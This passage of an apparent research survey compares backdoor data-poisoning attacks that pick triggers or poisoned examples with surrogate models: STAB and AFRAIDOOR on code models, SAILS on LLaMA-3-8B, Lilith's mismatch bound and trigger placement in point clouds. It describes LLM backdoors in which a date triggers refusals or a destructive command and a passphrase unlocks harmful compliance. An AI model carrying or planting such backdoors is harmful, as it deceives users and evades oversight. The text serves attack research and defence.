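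δ* = ρ ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖.

It then updates the original weights θ using the gradient computed at θ + δ*. The idea is that a solution that tolerates small changes to its weights probably reflects patterns found in other datasets too, not just peculiarities of one dataset.

This fits two earlier results. Somepalli and colleagues found that networks had more similar decision boundaries after such training, and Demontis and colleagues found that attacks transferred better from smoother surrogates. An attacker with a small dataset could train a point-cloud surrogate the same way, though nobody has shown that this improves the choice of trigger location.

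Sharpness-aware training explains only part of STAB's advantage over AFRAIDOOR. When Chang and colleagues removed it from STAB, the ASR for function names on PLBART fell by 1.6 to 4.7 points, depending on the victim's data. On the victim dataset with the largest drop, full STAB beat AFRAIDOOR by 8.4 points. STAB also chooses all the names in a sample jointly, while AFRAIDOOR chooses them one at a time. These figures average over surrogates trained on the same data as the victim and on different data, so they don't directly measure how much sharpness-aware training reduces the loss of ASR from a mismatch.

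The nine combinations do not isolate the effect of the amount of data either, because the collections differ in both content and size (50,000, 150,000 and 200,000 training examples). AFRAIDOOR's results partly fit what we would expect if more data made a better surrogate. For victims trained on either of the larger collections, the surrogate trained on the smallest always did worst. But for victims trained on the smallest collection, the surrogate trained on 200,000 examples usually did slightly worse than the one trained on 150,000.

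A difference in data affects the poisoned samples as well as the surrogate. In Chang and colleagues' scenario, the attacker makes the poisoned samples from their own code, so a victim with different data has to learn the trigger from samples unlike the rest of its training set. This may explain some of AFRAIDOOR's loss of effectiveness, rather than a poor choice of names. The architecture differed in every combination, because the surrogate was a small transformer and the victims were larger pretrained models.

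### Practising on a smaller scale

In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) tested choices of which examples to poison, made with much less clean data than the victim has. They fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-3-8B on ordinary instructions and a handful of poisoned ones. In one backdoor, a date at the start of a prompt makes the model refuse a harmless request. In another, the same date makes it output a destructive computer command. In a third, a passphrase makes it agree to a harmful request. With the model, clean data, trigger and number of poisoned examples all fixed, the ASR ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which examples were poisoned.

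Their method, SAILS, chooses a whole set of examples at once. It fine-tunes the model on many poisoned sets, measures the ASR-related loss for each, and trains a much smaller network, the scorer, to predict that loss from the set's text. The scorer can then rank millions of sets without further fine-tuning. Like the trial training by Ning and colleagues, SAILS measures how well a model learns the backdoor.

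To save computing time, Muhamed and colleagues trained the scorer on about 1,500 small runs and used it to choose sets for full-scale runs. The full-scale runs had 4.5 to 10 times as much clean data as the small ones. This range includes the ninefold difference between victim and surrogate in the point-cloud experiments. The table compares SAILS with random sets and with TRAK, which uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each example contributes to the backdoor.

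| Backdoor | Clean examples, small runs | Clean examples, full scale | Random sets, mean ASR | TRAK | SAILS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 200 | 900 | 20% | 48% | 80% |
| Command | 100 | 900 | 29% | 43% | 69% |
| Harmful compliance | 100 | 1,000 | 34% | 56% | 58% |

The small runs were therefore informative about the large ones, but an attacker who cannot see the victim would find them less useful than the table suggests. SAILS tried about ten of its top-ranked sets at full scale and kept the best, while the random figure is an average. The surrogate and victim were also the same language model, so they had no difference in architecture. Besides the change in the amount of clean data, the full-scale runs had more poisoned examples and twice as many passes through the data.

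Another test doubled the clean data but kept the poisoned examples the same. When every training step used all the data, the ASR of the sets chosen by SAILS fell to 0%. With ordinary training on small batches, it still reached 71% for some random seeds. So a poisoned set that works at one ratio of clean to poisoned data can fail at another, and the outcome depends on training details the attacker does not control. If the same holds for trigger locations, an attacker would need to know roughly how much clean data the trainer has.

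### Moving the choice to another language model

Muhamed and colleagues also used sets chosen for LLaMA-3-8B to poison nine other language models. They compared the best of ten chosen sets with the best of ten random ones. The best chosen set did better on six of the nine models for the refusal and compliance backdoors, but on only four for the command backdoor.

These counts are weak evidence of transfer. If chosen and random sets were equally good, the chosen ones would still win on at least six of nine models about 25% of the time. In the small runs on the surrogate, LLaMA-3-8B, SAILS beat the best of 1,500 random sets on all three backdoors. Its ASR was highest for the command backdoor, at 92%, but that backdoor transferred worst. A high ASR on the surrogate therefore doesn't reliably predict that a choice will transfer.

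Even access to the victim itself would not guarantee a good choice. TRAK uses the victim's own gradients, so it has no surrogate mismatch. But in Muhamed and colleagues' small-scale tests, its strongest version averaged an ASR of 56% with 1,500 trial runs, the same as the best of 1,500 random sets. SAILS averaged 77% with the same number of runs.

One reason is that TRAK scores each example separately and adds the scores, although examples can duplicate or complement one another. For the refusal backdoor, building the best set one example at a time gave an ASR of 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. The four examples that did best individually reached only 49% together.

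Searching more candidates for a high TRAK score can make the attack worse. On a smaller language model, Muhamed and colleagues enlarged the pool of candidate examples from 900 to 50,000. The highest TRAK scores rose, but the ASR of the selected sets fell from 36% to 16%. With more candidates, more of the top-ranked examples have scores that are too high by mistake. The location search in point clouds is probably less prone to this, because it requires only a small rise in the posterior, not the largest one. It can still accept a location where the rise is an error, particularly with many random starts and few source-class clouds.

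### A limit on the difference between surrogate and victim

In *Lilith*, Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) state mathematically how much the surrogate and victim can differ while their attack still works. They poison image data with one trigger, then at test time use a family of related triggers that don't appear in the training data. They use a surrogate to guide the choice of both the training trigger and the family.

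Each model turns an image into features and computes a score for every class from them. Take the average features of images with the training trigger as a centre. For either model, the argument uses three quantities:

- γ is the margin at the centre, meaning the target class's score minus the highest score of any other class.
- ρ is the reach of a test-time trigger, a distance from the centre that covers the features of at least a share 1 − δ of images with that trigger.
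- L limits how fast the scores change, so that moving the features by a distance d changes any class's score by at most Ld.

Suppose an image's features lie within ρ of the centre. The target's score can be at most Lρ lower than at the centre, and the best rival's score at most Lρ higher. The margin is therefore at least γ − 2Lρ, which is positive whenever

ζ = 2Lρ/γ < 1.

If the victim's ζ is below 1 for some trigger, the victim must assign the target label to at least a fraction 1 − δ of the images with that trigger.

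The attacker can work only with the surrogate's value, ζₛ, and needs a conclusion about the victim's, ζᵥ. Feng and colleagues therefore assume that

ζᵥ ≤ ζₛ + κ,

where κ is a constant that limits how much worse the victim can be than the surrogate. If the attacker keeps only triggers with ζₛ < 1 − κ, then ζᵥ is below 1 and the guarantee holds for the victim too.

A trigger can satisfy ζₛ < 1 − κ only if κ is below 1, because ζₛ cannot be negative. If κ = 0.3, for example, the attacker can keep any trigger whose ζₛ is below 0.7. If κ = 1, even a trigger with ζₛ = 0 might have ζᵥ = 1 on the victim, where the guaranteed margin is zero.

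The assumption is weaker than requiring the two decision boundaries to coincide. It also limits the difference in only one direction, because a victim that responds better than the surrogate cannot violate it. The inequality uses the poisoned victim, and training on the poisoned samples can increase that victim's margin γ and thereby reduce ζᵥ, so κ may be small even if the surrogate and the clean victim are very different.

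Feng and colleagues do not estimate κ, and their implementation does not estimate a global L for the surrogate. They test the assumption only indirectly, by measuring the ASR when the surrogate's data and architecture differ from the victim's. A high ASR does not establish that κ is small, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. A victim with ζᵥ = 2 might still give every triggered image the target label, for example if most scores change much more slowly than L allows.

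Across five datasets and five victim architectures, the family of triggers reached an attack success rate of at least 90% with 0.5% of the training data poisoned. The surrogate always differed from the victim in both data and architecture, so we can't tell whether a closer match would have raised the success rate.

Another comparison shows the surrogate's contribution more directly. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 victim, triggers drawn at random from the permitted range had a mean ASR of 75.0%. Keeping only those whose features on the surrogate were close to the training trigger's raised the mean to 93.5%. The surrogate was therefore useful even though the victim had different data and a different architecture. However, triggers spread evenly over the permitted range reached 91.4%, and Feng and colleagues list those under "bounded sampling" rather than feature screening. If the surrogate played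 no part in selecting them, much of the improvement did not require it.

Feng and colleagues also varied the size of the surrogate's dataset. More data improved the ASR of the trigger family, but the attack remained effective even with the smallest dataset they tried.

### A similar limit for trigger locations

A guarantee of the same kind for the location search would need much closer agreement. Let rₛ and rᵥ be the rises in the mean target posterior that a point at c causes in the surrogate and in the clean victim, and suppose that

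rᵥ ≥ rₛ − κ.

This κ is a difference between posteriors, so its size cannot be compared with the κ in *Lilith*. The search ensures that rₛ is at least ε, so rᵥ is at least ε − κ. With ε = 0.02, the clean victim's posterior is certain to rise only if κ is below 0.02, meaning that the victim's rise is always less than two percentage points short of the surrogate's.

The earlier example with floating material violates this limit. The target posterior rose by 0.040 in the surrogate and fell by 0.006 in the clean victim, so κ would have to be at least 0.046. The backdoor still worked, so a guarantee about the clean victim would help the attacker but is not necessary.

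A larger ε would allow a larger κ. If ε were 0.2, the clean victim's posterior would certainly rise for any κ below 0.2. However, the trigger would have to go farther from the object, where the surrogate's errors may also be larger.

### What these comparisons isolate

How much a mismatch weakens the attack seems to depend partly on how detailed the surrogate's choice is. Changing the architecture made little difference when the surrogate only had to tell similar classes from dissimilar ones or pick the centre of a car. Changing the data weakened AFRAIDOOR far more, and its surrogate had to choose variable names separately for every sample. Choosing a trigger location in a point cloud involves an intermediate level of detail, with three continuous coordinates shared by the whole source class. STAB makes choices as detailed as AFRAIDOOR's but lost little effectiveness, so how the attacker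 trains the surrogate and searches can matter as much as the level of detail.

Of these comparisons, only the one in *Lilith* varies just the size of the surrogate's dataset, and it uses the surrogate to choose a trigger pattern. The surrogates for text and for all-to-X attacks were trained on the victim's own training data, which an attacker who only contributes samples would not have. The code collections differ in content as well as size, and the small runs with LLaMA-3-8B differ from the large ones in several ways.

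Experiments on trigger location have tested little disagreement between models. Zhang and colleagues used surrogates with different architectures to choose the trigger's position, but the positions were broad categories on which the surrogates largely agreed. The earlier graph experiment had no separate surrogate.

A direct test in point clouds would be to train surrogates on, say, 250, 1,000 and 4,000 clouds, use each to choose a trigger location at the same distance from the object, and poison a separate victim with the trigger at each location. The test would need several surrogates for each training-set size, and few enough poisoned samples for the location to matter.
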